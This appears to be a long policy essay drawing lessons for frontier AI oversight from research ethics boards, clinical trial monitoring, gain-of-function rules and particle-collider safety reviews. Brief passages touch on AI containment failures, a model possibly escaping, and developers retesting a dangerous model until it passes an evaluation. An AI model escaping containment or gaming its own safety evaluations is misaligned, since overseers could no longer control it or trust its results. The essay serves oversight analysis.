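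Most companies choose their own monitoring committees and bind them to confidentiality. These committees could object in private but might find it hard to correct a company's press release. The closest arrangement in AI is METR's right to publish what it finds at Anthropic.

### How slow and inconsistent IRBs are

Researchers have complained about IRBs for decades, and the evidence supports some of the complaints. In the early 1980s, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three deliberately flawed research plans to IRBs at major American universities. The 22 boards that took part reached different decisions, and boards that agreed often gave different reasons.

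Lee Green and colleagues (2006) sought ethics approval for a study of routine care at 43 clinics run by the Department of Veterans Affairs. The study would expose patients to very little risk. One site decided that it needed no review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 sent it to the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. The researchers' staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process over 19 months.

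Inconsistency on this scale means that at least some of the boards were wrong, but it doesn't show which ones. The site that rejected the study was probably overcautious, but the strict boards may have been right about Goldman and Katz's flawed plans. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (2012) makes more careful claims than many critics do, and identifies multi-site studies as the case where review by many local boards is likely to be burdensome. It also found no national system for gathering evidence on how IRBs affect research.

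The government has since required most federally funded studies at several American sites to use a single IRB. This should save time, and it prevents conflicting decisions about the same study, such as the four different answers given by 43 boards. But a second board can no longer catch what the first one missed. The earlier arithmetic suggests that this loss is small if local boards tend to miss the same problems and larger if they don't, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

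### Whether IRBs protect people

In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady published a systematic review of 43 studies of American IRBs. The studies described who sat on the boards, how long reviews took and how much decisions varied, but could not establish how well the boards protected participants.

In an older survey summarised in the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, between 96% and 99% of IRB members and researchers agreed that review had protected people's rights and welfare at least to some extent. Yet nearly half of the social and behavioural scientists thought that the boards made judgements they weren't qualified to make. These opinions are useful, but board members have a reason to think well of their own work, and researchers don't see the harm that review prevented.

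Direct observation of boards gives a more mixed picture. Charles Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. About a fifth of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk did not discuss ways to reduce that risk. Members may have weighed the risks privately when they read the papers. Still, it's worrying that the panels spent so much time on the wording of consent forms and often skipped the central ethical judgement.

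Better evidence would be hard to collect. Serious injuries are rare in most research, no comparable group of studies goes without review, and many researchers drop a dangerous idea before submitting it because they know a board will read it. The Tuskegee study provides some indirect support. From 1932 to 1972, government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis without telling them what was happening. An IRB today would almost certainly refuse such a study. But Congress, the courts and the medical profession also changed their standards after Tuskegee became public, so the boards aren't solely responsible for the improvement.

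The most direct test of IRBs was a sting by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its investigators invented a medical device company whose address was a mailbox. They wrote a plan to test a fictitious product that surgeons would place inside women's bodies to help healing after operations, and sent the plan to three commercial IRBs.

Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that one board approved the plan unanimously after asking for simpler language in the consent form. The board wrote in its minutes that the product was "probably very safe". It had accepted a false claim that the FDA had already cleared the device, though it could have checked the claim in a public database, and it never asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the plan. The other two boards asked questions that the investigators couldn't answer.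 A manager at one called the plan "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". None of the three questioned the lead researcher's forged medical licence.

The investigators also invented an IRB and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it plans for invasive surgery at a new site, and five more companies enquired. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the fake board and then accepted it as the reviewer for the fake company. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month and did not verify the information in them.

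The approval by one board out of three can't be read as a failure rate, because the investigators chose boards with light paperwork and tested resistance to fraud, which is rarer than honest error. The two boards that withheld approval were also commercial, so charging a fee does not by itself make a board careless. But a dishonest sponsor needs only one lenient board, and the sting showed that such a sponsor could find one or even set one up.

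Commercial boards have become much more important since then. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) calls them "independent" because they are not part of the institutions that conduct or sponsor the research. Their share of research on certain investigational drugs rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, while mergers, partly driven by private equity investors, reduced their number. They are more independent of a hospital than its own staff would be, but their financial independence is weak because they depend on fees from researchers and sponsors, who can take the next study elsewhere.

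Federal inspectors visit few boards of any kind. About 1,800 organisations run roughly 2,300 American IRBs. The health department's research protection office aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, visiting every organisation would take at least 450 years. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year. When it reviewed its own practice in 2024, it found that commercial boards handled about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it had selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each commercial board at least once every five years.

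GAO also found that neither agency had assessed how well IRBs protect people. It asked them to bring experts together to look for a way to do so. In October 2024 a public panel discussed four approaches, but the department did not adopt a new one. Penn LDI's *Evaluating the Quality of Research Ethics Review and Oversight*, which describes a 2020 study of tools for rating IRBs, had already concluded that researchers needed to develop meaningful measures of outcomes.

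After half a century and thousands of ethics boards, medical researchers still have very little evidence of what ethics review prevents, though they know a lot about what it costs. This is a discouraging precedent for an AI company thinking of setting up its own board. The company would do better to decide at the start what it will record, such as each objection the board raises, what the developers changed in response and what happened after release.

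### Jesse Gelsinger

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Arizona, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild form of an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and he controlled it with diet and medicine. The trial, which could not cure him, was meant to find a safe dose of a virus carrying a working copy of the gene, so that doctors might later treat babies with the fatal form.

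The researchers had considered testing the treatment on dying newborns, but a bioethicist at the university advised that desperate parents could not freely consent, so the team recruited fairly healthy adults instead. The argument about consent was reasonable, but following it moved the risk to people who had more to lose.

The university's IRB approved the trial, the FDA allowed it, and an NIH committee on gene transfer discussed it in public. FDA investigators later found several failures that these reviews had not prevented. The researchers had continued the trial after some earlier participants suffered liver reactions serious enough that they should have halted it and told the FDA. Gelsinger's ammonia level had been above the limit in the trial plan shortly before he received the virus. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after high doses of a related virus. The researchers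 had also told the NIH committee that they would inject the virus into an ordinary vein, but after discussions with the FDA they injected it into an artery leading to the liver, apparently without the committee's knowledge.

The director of the university's gene therapy institute had founded a company that stood to profit from the research, and both he and the university owned shares in it. A university committee had examined this conflict of interest and let the work continue under conditions. In 2005 the university and a participating hospital paid the government about $1 million in total to settle the case, without admitting wrongdoing.

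Each body had approved part of the trial, but all of them relied mainly on the researchers for information. A monitoring committee might have recognised the earlier liver reactions as a reason to stop. At the time, sponsors seldom set up such committees for small, early trials, and the FDA still called them generally unnecessary at that stage in its 2006 guidance. The FDA is more favourable in its 2024 draft, and notes that sponsors now use them in some early trials for serious diseases.

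A committee would have helped only if the researchers had reported problems to it. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH asked other teams using similar viruses about their patients and learned of 691 serious problems. Its rules required researchers to report such problems promptly, but they had done so for only 39. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's committees had the same weakness, because they too depended on researchers' reports.

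### What AI development lacks

As in clinical trials, frontier AI companies could have one body judge a project's aims beforehand and another follow the results. The conditions that make the second body useful would be harder to reproduce.

Researchers running a clinical trial write the dose, the patients, the main measure and the analysis into a protocol before they begin, and they normally need the IRB's permission to change it. An AI developer changes the model, its tools and its safeguards continually, often in response to the latest test results. Customers may already be using a new version by the time a committee has enough results to judge the previous one.

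Trials also have an agreed endpoint, and death is easy to count. AI companies mostly measure substitutes, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. CAST showed the risk of relying on substitutes, because the drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats but increased deaths. A model that refuses more test questions may likewise be no safer when a determined attacker uses it. The harms that worry companies most are also too rare to use as an endpoint. A committee can't wait for several catastrophes before it acts, so it would have to count near misses, such as containment failures, and hope that they predict more serious harm.

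The most dangerous effects have no comparison group, because a cyberattack, for example, harms people who never used the model. For more common harms, such as loneliness, a company could create a comparison group by giving a new chatbot feature to a random half of its users. An outside committee could then compare how lonely the two groups became before the product team saw the results. This would need the users' consent and probably review by an IRB.

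AI developers run their own tests and see the scores at once, with almost no blinding. Repeated looks at the data can lead a drug trial to find an effect that isn't there, whereas an AI company under pressure to release is more likely to conclude wrongly that its model is safe. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous model one time in 20 (an invented figure), and the company makes a trivial change after each failure and tries again. If the runs are independent, the model has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Genuine fixes deserve a new test, but a committee should ask for every run because it can't tell from the final score whether the company fixed the model or just kept retesting it.

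A data monitoring committee only advises, as Axon's ethics board did, but the sponsor it advises answers to a regulator. A sponsor that ignores a warning about deaths must still report serious safety findings to the FDA, which can ask for the committee's records and refuse to approve the drug. An AI company doesn't need approval from an American agency or the European Commission to release a frontier model, so its advisory committee has less influence than a medical one with the same formal powers.

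A stopping rule is the easiest part of clinical trial oversight to borrow, because a company can write one without waiting for a regulator. Before a training run or a risky evaluation, the company could specify which events will trigger a pause, who outside the team will be told and who can allow the work to restart. Otherwise staff have to decide during the work whether a warning sign is serious enough to stop, as OpenAI's staff had to in June 2026.

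## Genetic engineering and dangerous pathogens: local committees and national boards

A biosafety committee mostly protects people who never agreed to take part in the research, such as a laboratory's cleaners and neighbours, whereas an IRB protects a study's participants. In the United States, local biosafety committees have overseen genetic engineering since the 1970s. They set the required containment, meaning the equipment, working practices and building design that keep an organism inside the laboratory. National boards have advised the government on experiments that looked new or unusually dangerous. The government has redesigned the national level of oversight several times, while the local committees have changed only modestly.

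### Two levels of review after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some of them worried about what they might create. In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked colleagues to put off certain risky experiments and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee. The NIH did so that October, according to a timeline from the National Academies. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and proposed that the research go ahead with safeguards. The following year the NIH issued guidelines for institutions that took its money, so a company that paid for its own research did not have to follow them.

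Under the guidelines, riskier organisms need stricter containment. A researcher can work with a harmless bacterium on an open bench but needs a sealed suit and filtered air for the deadliest viruses. The Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) at each university or hospital decides which level a project needs and whether the laboratory can provide it. At least two committee members must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community's interests in health and the environment (quoted in University of Miami, 2014).

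Some communities wanted more than two seats on an IBC. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted part of the work at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to study it. After hearing both sides for months, the panel recommended letting the research resume under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The episode is good evidence that lay people can follow a technical dispute, though the residents had far more time for this one question than an IBC's outside members have for the many applications they review.

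The national body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), handled experiments that the existing rules prohibited or did not fit. It debated them in public and advised the NIH's director, who decided. From 1978 its members included lawyers, ethicists and others from outside biology, so it could discuss whether an experiment was acceptable as well as how to contain it. In 1990 it approved the first trial meant to treat a patient by adding a gene, after years of public debate about what such a trial should have to show. An IBC, by contrast, mostly judges how to do an experiment safely and seldom whether anyone should do it.

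### Why the national committee lost its role

The RAC was set up to guide laboratory research, but by the 1980s scientists wanted to test engineered organisms outdoors. In 1983 the committee backed a plan by University of California scientists to spray potato plants with a modified bacterium that would protect them from frost. Opponents sued, and a federal judge blocked the test because the NIH had not properly assessed the environmental effects. Agencies with legal powers over pesticides and crops then took over such decisions. Morgan's *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role* describes how this shift left the committee unsure of its job.

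The NIH also relaxed its review of gene therapy. Researchers at first had to satisfy both the RAC and the FDA, as well as their own IRB and IBC, before starting a trial. In 1996 the NIH's director proposed abolishing the RAC. After objections, the NIH kept it as a public forum but ended its role in approving trials. Jesse Gelsinger's death in a gene therapy trial in 1999 brought the forum renewed attention, but by 2013 the Institute of Medicine had concluded that most gene therapy trials no longer needed individual review there. In 2019 the NIH ended these reviews because they duplicated the FDA's work, and turned the RAC into a panel on emerging technologies.

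The NIH had a strong case on safety. The FDA sees more of the data and can refuse permission, and a committee for novel experiments has less to do once the experiments become routine. But the FDA reviews applications in private, so open debate was the part of the RAC's work that it did not duplicate. In an older history of the RAC, the NIH called transparency and access the committee's "defining characteristics" and credited them with winning public acceptance of the technology. The NIH was praising its own committee, however, and nobody has tested the claim.

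### The bird-flu studies of 2011

H5N1 bird flu has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes from one person to another. Two NIH-funded teams wanted to know whether that could change, one led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin. Each team made a version of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study human flu.

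This was dual-use research, meaning work with a legitimate purpose whose results someone could misuse. The findings could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, but could also help someone make one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens*, the dispute over the two studies brought the term "gain of function" into wider policy debate. The term refers to any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability.

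The government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose members come mainly from biology, medicine and security. In December 2011 the board recommended that the papers leave out details that would let others repeat the work. It had heard from experts on influenza and public health and judged that the possible harm outweighed the benefits, according to *The NSABB Recommendations*. This was a judgement about acceptability, although the board consisted mostly of technical experts.

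By this time the NIH had selected and funded the projects, the laboratories had made the viruses, and the teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The board could no longer suggest safer experiments or ask whether anyone should do these. It could advise only on how much to publish, and some of the results had already circulated among other scientists.

A panel convened by the World Health Organization backed full publication in February 2012, as MDedge's *U.S. Biosecurity Board Synchs with WHO on H5N1 Flu Papers* reported. The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions and reversed its advice. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper. It also voted 12 to 6 to support publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper, but asked for further revisions, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

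The board had new information, because both teams had supplied more data and explained their results better. Kawaoka thought that members now understood the work's value to public health, he told Scientific American in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. There was also a practical problem with the December advice. The government had no workable system for giving the missing details to health officials and vaccine researchers while keeping them from everyone else. Michael Osterholm, a member who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they got. (Osterholm directs CIDRAP, the research centre whose news service covered the votes.)

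New data is a good reason to change a recommendation, but more data might not have resolved the disagreement over Fouchier's paper. The board members had much the same information, and a third of them still disagreed with the rest, at least partly over how much risk was worth taking.

The board could only advise. NSABB (2012) sent its recommendations to the NIH's director and the health secretary, who accepted them, and both papers were published by June. A company that first consults an ethics board when a model is ready for release does so about as late as the government consulted NSABB. The company can still withhold the model, but the model already exists, so someone could steal it or it could escape.

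### The rules since 2012

The government began to correct the timing of reviews while the board was still meeting. A policy issued in March 2012 required agencies to look for dual-use risks in the research they funded, and another in 2014 gave institutions a similar duty. That year the government also paused funding for some gain-of-function work while it considered stricter rules.

| Rule | What it covers | Who reviews a project | What became of it |
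|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 policy on institutions | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents | The institution, which reports to the funder | Replaced in 2026 |
| 2017 framework | Proposals that might create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen | A health department committee, if the funder refers the project | Replaced in 2026 |
| 2024 policy | Many more agents and kinds of experiment | The institution and the funder | An order to revise or replace it came the day before it was due to take effect |
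| 2026 policy | Any biological agent, if the work could make it more dangerous with serious effects on society | The researcher, the institution and the funder, then a single national body for risky cases | Agencies were still preparing to apply it in mid-November 2026 |

The 2017 framework improved the national review by moving it to before the money went out. But very few projects reached that review. Press accounts mention about three, two of which continued Fouchier's and Kawaoka's work. There may have been few projects of this kind, or funders may have read the definition narrowly. Outsiders could not tell which, because the committee worked in private. It did not give its members' names even to the GAO, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. The group campaigns against such research, but it also reports the committee's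 side. Chris Hassell, the chair, said NIH staff had received threats over their perceived involvement.

In May 2024 the government announced a broader policy, to take effect a year later. COGR, an association of research universities, warned that it would place substantial new burdens on researchers and their institutions. On 5 May 2025, one day before the policy was due to start, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function". The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed the research that the 2024 policy would have covered. Reason (2025) reported that the deadline passed in September without a replacement. The new policy took 441 days.

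Forty projects stayed suspended in the meantime, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it was odd for it to dominate a list meant to prevent laboratory-made pandemics.

### The 2026 policy

The United States Government (2026) banned federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July. To meet the policy's definition, the work must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent spread more easily, resist treatment or evade a vaccine. It must also be capable of "significant negative societal consequences". If it is uncertain whether a project meets this definition, the government can still fund it after a national review.

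A researcher starts by stating in writing whether a proposal could fall within the definition, and the institution certifies the answer. If it could, the institution's own review body, which must have at least five members with relevant expertise in the life sciences, helps the researcher compare the risks with the benefits. If the funder wants to support the project, it needs a full assessment and a plan to keep the work outside the ban. The funder sends both documents to a new national body, which should make its recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 if the review is urgent.

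ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from the health department's preparedness office, calls this "a single, clear standard", but many scientists disagree. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, thinks agencies could make the policy anything from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that it preferred investment in safe laboratories and training to a ban that might stop useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

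The definition is hard to apply consistently, partly because it combines a risk estimate with an acceptability judgement. A microbiologist can estimate how likely a virus is to become more transmissible, but whether the consequences would be "significant" is partly a question of values. According to a footnote, reviewers should also weigh the potential benefit of new medical treatments. Two careful reviewers could therefore agree on every fact about an experiment and still classify it differently, even though the policy looks like a technical test.

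The national body should be easier to scrutinise than the 2017 committee. It must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year, and its required fields of expertise include ethics. But it is less independent than the policy's term "independent third-party" suggests. The agencies that fund the research set it up, its members include government officials, and it only makes recommendations.

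The policy also has a gap in that it doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make such an agent. An interagency group will monitor research that combines AI and biology.

The agencies had until 18 October to set up the national body and until 17 November to tell institutions how to comply. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says flagged projects will stay paused until NIH has set its own requirements. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still described the projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance. The government does not appear to have announced the body's members by then.

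### When researchers decide whether to ask

All of these rules depend heavily on researchers recognising when their own work is risky. Researchers know the experiment best and can raise a concern before anyone else has read the proposal. But they also want the grant, and most presumably think their work is safe.

In 2022, for example, Boston University scientists altered the Covid virus and tested it on mice. The university's committee had approved the work, and the university argued that it didn't need the NIH's permission because NIH grants had not paid for these experiments. The NIH rebuked it for not asking. The altered virus turned out to be less lethal than the original strain, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022). Nobody could have been certain of that beforehand, so it doesn't show that the university was right not to ask.

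The 2026 policy adds checks on researchers' answers. Funders must review the statement for every proposal they are considering, and the national body may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the "no" answers each year. Even at the full 25%, a wrong "no" has a 75% chance of not being audited. If a university submits four wrong answers, there is about a 32% chance that none will be audited.

The penalties are severe enough to matter at those odds. An institution or researcher who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. These penalties can apply to failing to recognise a danger as well as to lying. Some researchers will therefore report too much or drop borderline projects. The biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall told Huxiu's source that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. Others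 may keep answering "no" because a "yes" means months of extra work. The number of "yes" answers alone won't show which effect is stronger, but the audits could if the national body publishes how many wrong answers it finds.

Random audits would also suit OpenAI, where the Safety Advisory Group's involvement in stage reviews is optional. The group could check a sample of the models it hadn't reviewed.

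### What is known about local committees

For a long time outsiders could learn little about how IBCs worked. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small campaign group, asked hundreds of them for their minutes and reported that many sent nothing useful and some had hardly met. That May, Patterson (2004) told committees in *Minutes of Institutional Biosafety Committee Meetings* that the NIH's guidelines did not prescribe minute-taking in detail and left institutions free to develop their own practices.

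The group's requests for records had a larger effect at Texas A&M University. A laboratory worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in 2006, and the university did not report the infection to the federal government as the law required. It reported the case in 2007, after the group began asking for documents. Federal officials suspended the university's work on the most dangerous agents, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. The group exposed this failure without having any formal role, though one case can't show how common such failures are.

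*Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) analyses replies from 520 biosafety and biosecurity professionals in the United States, surveyed in the spring of 2024. Many skipped questions, so the totals vary. Of the 392 who reported how many biosafety specialists their institution had, 87 reported one or none. Only 17 of 295 spent most of their time on biosecurity, which deals with theft and misuse rather than accidents.

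Fifty of the 407 who answered did not know whether their workplace did research covered by the dual-use policy, and 44 of 361 did not know whether it did work that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. Both figures are about one in eight, a high share for people whose job is laboratory safety. Some may have junior or specialised roles, and a colleague may know the answer. The survey recorded what staff believed and did not examine committee decisions.

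About 52% of academic respondents said their institution reviewed dual-use experiments that the federal policy did not cover, compared with 28% in commercial organisations. This result favours local review, because it suggests that many universities do more than the policy requires.

Better evidence may soon be available. Since June 2025 the NIH has posted the membership of every registered IBC and has expected institutions to post their minutes online. NIH's *Points To Consider When Generating IBC Meeting Minutes for Public Posting* (2025) asks for minutes that show the public, as well as the NIH, that a committee is doing its job. Researchers could now count how often committees meet and send projects back, and check whether the outside members attend, but nobody appears to have published such a study.

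In August 2026 the NIH proposed replacing its guidelines. IBCs would review natural organisms that cause human disease as well as genetically altered ones, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). Committees would have to use a standard template for minutes, and could let one member approve certain low-risk work for the whole committee (NIH 2026). Institutions would have to post every incident report on a public website, including those too minor to send to the NIH (NIH 2026). The draft keeps the minimum of two outside members, according to CITI Program's *Draft NIH Biosafety Policy*, and the NIH was still considering comments on the draft in November.

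### Local knowledge and local income

Members of a local committee can inspect the laboratory themselves. They may know that a freezer alarm keeps failing or that a new student has had little training, which a national panel would not learn from an application. They can also act quickly. A project that goes to the new national body may wait 90 days for a recommendation, on top of the funder's own review, and putting thousands of routine experiments through that would be wasteful.

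The main objection is that the institution has a financial interest in the research it reviews. A university receives overhead payments on its grants, and most committee members work for the university. They may also have to judge a colleague who will judge them next year. On a committee of twelve, the two outsiders can ask awkward questions, but the other ten can outvote them. The 2026 policy forbids members of the new institutional review bodies from having conflicts of interest with the research they review, but it only encourages institutions to include local people.

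An institution also has selfish reasons to be careful, as Texas A&M learned from its fine and suspension. Those reasons are strongest when an accident's harm would be local. If a technician catches a disease from a sample, the university knows the victim and probably pays. If an altered virus escaped and spread around the world, nearly all the victims would live elsewhere, and no university could compensate them. Local committees are therefore well suited to choosing gloves, cabinets and ventilation, but not to deciding whether a scientific result is worth a small chance of a pandemic. An AI company's internal committee has the same problem, and it usually lacks the two outside members that these local committees have.

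Some members of Congress want to take that second decision away from both the institutions and the funders. Bills introduced in March 2025 would create an independent board to review and approve federal funding for high-risk life sciences research, according to the GAO. The Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would call it the Life Sciences Research Security Board. The bill's sponsor, Rand Paul, reported it to the full Senate that September. Unlike the RAC, the NSABB or the new national body, this board would have the power to approve or refuse funding. It would have no authority over privately funded research, because its power would come from federal grants.

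## Particle colliders: safety reviews by physicists alone

American biosafety committees must have at least two outside members, but particle colliders, which smash protons or atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light, have had no comparable panel. When people began asking whether a new collider could destroy the Earth, the laboratories asked physicists to assess the risk. The first panel estimated the risk and also called it comfortably small, although deciding how much risk is acceptable requires more than physics.

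### Who wrote and checked the reports

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, collides gold nuclei to recreate matter as it was just after the Big Bang. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, traces the public alarm to 1999, when readers of *Scientific American* wrote in to ask whether RHIC might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it couldn't, but mentioned another possibility, a "strangelet". This is a hypothetical lump of matter rich in strange quarks, which are heavier than the quarks in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets could be stable and negatively charged, one might keep absorbing nuclei until it had consumed the planet. Wilczek thought this implausible too, but the press reported it.

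Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to write a report. On 19 July, before they had finished, he announced that responsible scientists had found "no chance" of disaster, according to Physics World. In August the panel's chair, Robert Jaffe, told a student newspaper that a director faced with an "absurd" safety question had to take it seriously or damage his laboratory's reputation. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) concluded that evidence, theory or both firmly excluded every proposed disaster. Brookhaven National Laboratory announced the report in *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999), dated 6 October. The laboratory had celebrated the collider's commissioning two days earlier, so any other conclusion would have been very awkward.

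CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, commissioned two safety reports on its Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) found no basis for any conceivable threat. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) updated that study and reached the same conclusion. The president of the CERN Council, which represents the member governments, then asked for an independent opinion, which the CERN Scientific Policy Committee gave in its *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*.

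| Report | Who asked for it | Who wrote it | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999, RHIC | Brookhaven's director | Four physicists, none employed by Brookhaven | Outside critics, after publication |
| 2003, LHC | CERN's management | Six physicists, one of them at CERN | The authors of the 2008 report |
| 2008, LHC | CERN's management | Five physicists, four of them at CERN | Five outside physicists, then the full Scientific Policy Committee |

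According to CERN, the full committee of 20 external scientists unanimously endorsed the 2008 report. This was a much better check than Brookhaven had arranged, but the field is small. Peter Braun-Munzinger, one of the five outside physicists, had co-written strangelet calculations that the 1999 panel used. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the 2008 report, had co-written the paper on black holes that the report relied on most.

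### The cosmic-ray argument

All three panels had to judge an experiment that nobody could try on a small scale first. They looked for places where nature had already done it. For strangelets, the simplest version of the argument goes like this:

1. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include iron nuclei. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop them, so they hit iron in its soil.
2. About 10²⁸ such collisions have happened since the Moon formed. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years.
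3. If RHIC were going to make even one dangerous strangelet, the Moon should have produced about 10¹⁷ of them.
4. The Moon is still there.

The comparison between colliders and cosmic rays striking the Moon is weakest on speed. Because the Moon is stationary, whatever a cosmic-ray collision produces keeps moving fast and may break up before it can do harm, whereas head-on collisions in a collider can leave debris almost at rest. The Brookhaven panel therefore had to assume how many strangelets produced on the Moon would have survived long enough to be dangerous. On its preferred assumptions, the safety margin was still about five billion. If only collisions at RHIC's full energy counted, the margin fell to about 10,000, which the panel called "a comfortable margin of error".

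Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, working at CERN, considered a worse case in which no strangelet made on the Moon would survive, so they turned to cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of the resulting strangelets would be slow enough to end up inside new stars, which would then explode. Astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy in a thousand years, and the group used that rate to set an upper limit on the risk.

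The LHC's critics worried more about tiny black holes. The Earth has survived more than 3 × 10²² hits by cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy, equivalent to about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes. But this evidence had the same gap, because an uncharged black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might stay.

Most physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed directly. Ellis and colleagues didn't want to depend on that. A black hole that failed to evaporate would probably also keep its electric charge, because the process that removes charge relies on very similar physics. Billions of charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth, with no visible effect. A black hole would therefore be dangerous only if it lost its charge but didn't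 evaporate.

Even then, white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop fast, uncharged black holes. If the black holes grew quickly, they would have destroyed such stars long ago, yet astronomers observe old ones. If they grew slowly, the Earth would survive for billions of years. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee called this a "safety proof" for the LHC, but said the white-dwarf argument would need more work for colliders of much higher energy.

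### Kent's calculation

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, mostly left the physics alone and asked whether the numbers were small enough. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which appeared in a journal the following year, started from the CERN group's main result, that the chance of RHIC destroying the Earth in ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 50 million. Most people ignore a personal risk of that size. But about six billion people were alive at the time, and

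2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120

so the result allowed up to 120 expected deaths, meaning the average number over many imaginary runs of the experiment. The Brookhaven panel's most cautious bound, after it had revised its figures, was 10⁻⁵, which allows 60,000. Kent thought that no government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. On the usual assumption that people would rather avoid a gamble with lives, a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certain loss of the same expected number.

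These figures are upper limits, and Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero. But he showed that the limits were much less reassuring than the physicists who set them had believed. Brookhaven's margin of 10,000 meant that if a disaster at RHIC were certain, the Moon should have been exposed to about 10,000 dangerous strangelets. If the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the Moon should have been exposed to about one, with a 37% chance of none. The Moon's survival therefore can't rule out a risk of that size. The CERN group made a similar mistake when it wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. The group's own limit would allow about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that time.

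Kent also compared the limits with British policy on radioactive waste, which in effect tolerated no more than a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing about five people. Scaling this up to the world's population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting the future generations who would never be born lowers the limit to about 10⁻²². People can reasonably reject the second figure, since they disagree about how much unborn generations count, but physicists have no special authority on that question.

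De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. The Brookhaven panel was more receptive to the criticism. It tightened its calculations by a factor of ten, deleted the reassuring phrases and wrote that it would not try to decide what upper limit was acceptable.

That was honest, but nobody else took on the decision. Kent understood that the government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the original report, and he knew of no attempt to get new approval. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still linked to the uncorrected version. He complained that "theoretical physicists and administrators" had chosen the standard without involving members of the public or specialists in risk.

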